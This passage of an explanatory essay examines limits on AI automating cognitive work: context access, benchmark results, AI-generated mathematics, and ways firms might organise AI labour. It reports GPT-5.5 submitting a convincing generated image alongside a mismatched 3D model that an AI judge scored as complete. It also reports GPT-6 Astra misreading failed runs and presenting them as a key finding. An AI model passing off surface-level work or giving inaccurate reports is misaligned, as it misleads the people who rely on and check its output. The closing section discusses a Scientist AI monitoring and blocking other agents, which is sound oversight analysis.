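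Appel and colleagues treated longer output as a rough sign of a more complex task. Because customers pay for every token they send, they have a reason to send only what Claude needs. The researchers concluded that complex work needs disproportionately more context, and that access to information might limit such work more than the model's ability does. For example, a programmer can usually give Claude all the code for a project, because it is in one place, but a sales plan for an important client may depend on what several sales staff remember about that client.

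The conclusion is plausible, but the figures are only indirect evidence for it. Output length can be a poor measure of difficulty, as when a lawyer needs Claude to find one dangerous clause in a 200-page contract. Input length also explains only about 29% of the variation in output length, and some models of the time made poor use of long inputs. However, the data include only tasks that customers had managed to set up. They omit tasks that firms abandoned because they couldn't assemble the information, so the problem could be larger than the data suggest.

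Price seems to have mattered less. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use, which implies that a 10% cost reduction would increase use by about 3%. Appel and colleagues call this estimate preliminary. It compares different tasks rather than tracking the same task through a price cut, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in customers being insensitive to price. Even so, the estimate gives little support to the idea that customers were mainly waiting for cheaper models.

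### When somebody supplies the materials

Some tests give the model everything it needs at the start. They show how much work AI could do if firms had already solved the problem of gathering information.

For GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. In one task, the model plays an account manager at a medical equipment company and has to produce a quote from a client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. Experts then compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which.

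The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects, most of which freelancers had completed for paying clients. One is a minute-long animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another is a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

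| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Research, reports and spreadsheets | Design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Top score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Top score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Main omissions | Tacit knowledge, private data, company software, talking to people | Talking to clients, working in a team |

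Lack of access can't explain why the February scores differ so much, because both tests supply the materials. Current models are much worse at long projects with visual or audio results. When Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the failures of the first agents they tested, they judged 45.6% of the deliverables to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete. More connections to the client's systems wouldn't have fixed problems such as childish drawings.

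The models have improved since then. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%.) The agents also had better conditions than those in the original test, as each had up to 24 hours, a computer with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its drafts. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better tools as well as better models.

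Checking the work is another obstacle. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human judges on older models. The judge then estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9% of the projects, but people had accepted only 6.3%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and AI judges often can't use the software well enough. Until they can, a person has to check the work, even if the agent has all the access it needs.

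### What happens when the model has to find the materials

Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse even though it still had all the files, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test that comes closer to an ordinary job. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave models some of its regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards it sets for its staff. The models had to gather context and use tools for themselves. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

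Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra had the access it needed to run the experiment, but it misinterpreted the missing answers and reported them as an important finding about the models.

Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. This suggests that firms may automate work one task at a time as models become reliable at each, while people keep passing materials between the automated tasks and the rest.

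Brand and Burnham expect something similar even if models get perfect scores on tests such as GDPval. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning and delegating them and checking the results. In terms of Amdahl's law, the remaining human share would be the work that these tests leave out.

### Mathematics with almost no access

Mathematics is a good counterexample to the claim that cognitive work depends on information in particular systems. A model could do outstanding mathematics without being connected to any organisation's systems, because a problem may fit on one page, most of the relevant research is public, and proving a theorem doesn't require changing anyone's records.

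In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it hadn't made available to customers, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that they include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A month earlier, The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported the company's claim that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for how fluids move.

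Mathematicians hadn't independently verified most of this work when OpenAI released it. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the problem mathematicians care about.

If a good share of the results are correct, they show that AI can do very difficult cognitive work with little integration. They also show how people can remain a bottleneck without carrying any information. If an expert needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person almost 14 years. Lean can shorten this greatly, but most professions have no program that can check every step of their work, such as a marketing plan.

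Some other work is similarly self-contained, such as translating a novel or solving a well-specified programming problem. Someone still has to choose the task and use the result, but neither step has to take long. These jobs are exceptions to the argument's first premise, but they don't refute its conclusion about nearly all cognitive work, because answering customers, treating patients and managing staff depend on facts that change every day and aren't public.

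### Four ways to organise the work

How much integration AI needs also depends on who does the rest of the work. Writers have proposed four broad arrangements:

| Arrangement | Reach | Authority | Coupling | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI joins a firm as a remote worker | Similar to an employee's | Can start low and grow | Can stay at the pace of human colleagues | Lower while people can still do the job |
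| People rebuild the firm around AI | Wide | High for routine decisions | Often tighter, with fewer handovers | High |
| AI does every job in the firm | Wide | Almost complete | Very tight inside the firm | Almost total |
| AI advises and people act | Can be wide, but only for reading | None | Loose | Low or high |

#### A remote worker

Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" would use the accounts, managers and permissions that firms already have for people, so a firm wouldn't have to redesign anything first. The firm could also widen the AI's permissions gradually, and hire a person for the same job if the AI did badly.

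Some of the necessary skills already exist. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as able to update customer records, organise calendars and draft emails. But a job is more than a collection of such tasks, and Epoch's results suggest the best models still misjudge the parts that nobody has specified.

Even a capable human assistant can be hard to use. Branwen notes in *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* that some remote-assistant companies make new customers fill in forms and take a short course before assigning them an assistant.

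He also thinks people might find it hard to outsource work to AI until it can suddenly replace them entirely. Someone who can't explain a job well enough to hand over parts of it might still lose the job to a system that can learn all of it. If he is right, slow progress with AI assistants wouldn't be good evidence that drop-in workers are far away.

#### A firm rebuilt around AI

A firm could instead change the work so that AI needs less background knowledge. Suppose an insurer's staff piece together each claim from emails, phone calls and an old database. An AI doing their job would have to learn to do the same. If the insurer replaces these sources with one form that collects the policy number, photographs and repair estimate, a model can settle small claims immediately, and people can handle the disputed ones.

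The argument for rebuilding is that it removes the need to move information from place to place, instead of automating that work. Appel and colleagues similarly suggest that some firms will have to reorganise and bring their information together before they can use AI for complex work. Factories also got the most from electric motors by reorganising.

But a rebuilt firm is hard to change back, and its design may not suit later models. The insurer might divide each claim into 12 small steps because current models lose track of longer tasks. Two years later, a better model could handle the whole claim, and the 12 steps would only slow it down. A firm that had waited for a drop-in worker would have avoided the expense of rebuilding, but it would have gone two years without the benefits.

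#### A firm staffed by AI

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, goes further in his essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025). He argues that people focus too much on how intelligent each AI worker will be and overlook the advantages of being digital. A company can't copy its best engineer, but it could make thousands of copies of an AI engineer, each with the same skills and knowledge of the company. The copies could share what they learn, and a central AI manager could follow far more of the firm's work than any human chief executive.

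In such a firm, no information would exist only in an employee's head, and nobody would have to carry it between departments. This would remove most of the human work that limits the firm's overall speedup under Amdahl's law. The AI workers would be very closely integrated with one another, but the firm would still need connections to customers, banks and suppliers.

Copying workers also copies their mistakes, and if every AI accountant misread the same tax rule, there would be no human accountant to notice. In the experiments with teams of agents, messages between agents often lost important details, which is another reason for doubt, although Patel expects future AI workers to share knowledge much more directly. The law may also require people. A British company, for instance, must have at least one human director.

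OpenAI's research department is far from this arrangement, even though few organisations use AI more. The Tribune reports OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By that count, people still do about a quarter of the work, though an agent-workday may not be equivalent to a human one. OpenAI also says that people set the research priorities and judge the results, which may be the hardest parts of the work to hand over to AI.

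#### An adviser that doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes giving AI much less power to act. It describes a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions about them. The system would report how uncertain it was and have no goals of its own to pursue in the world.

This could provide much of the value of AI while giving the system very little authority. A system that suggests a new drug or proves a theorem doesn't need to run the clinical trial or publish the proof. People could question its reasoning before acting on it. Karnofsky made a similar case for tool AI, but Bengio and colleagues also want to train the system differently, so that it doesn't develop goals as a by-product of learning to be useful.

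Branwen's objection to tool AI also applies to this proposal as a way to automate most cognitive work. If a person has to carry out every recommendation, a company that handles thousands of small decisions a day still needs a large staff. An adviser could make those employees better informed without reducing their number very much.

A compromise is to divide an agent's work between separate systems. To achieve anything, an agent needs a goal, an understanding of the situation, a plan and a way to act. A person could set the goal, one model could write the plan, and a simple program with permission for only a few kinds of action could carry it out. For example, the planning model would have no direct access to the payroll, and the program that pays wages couldn't do anything else on its own.

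This makes each part easier to test. But like separating the agent that reads messages from the one that makes payments, it provides protection only if the program rejects bad plans or a person still reviews important plans.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could do some of this reviewing. It would estimate the chance that another agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. A firm could then let its agents work without a person approving each step. To do the job well, though, the Scientist AI would need to see what the agents were doing across all the firm's systems and be able to stop them, so it would no longer be only an adviser.
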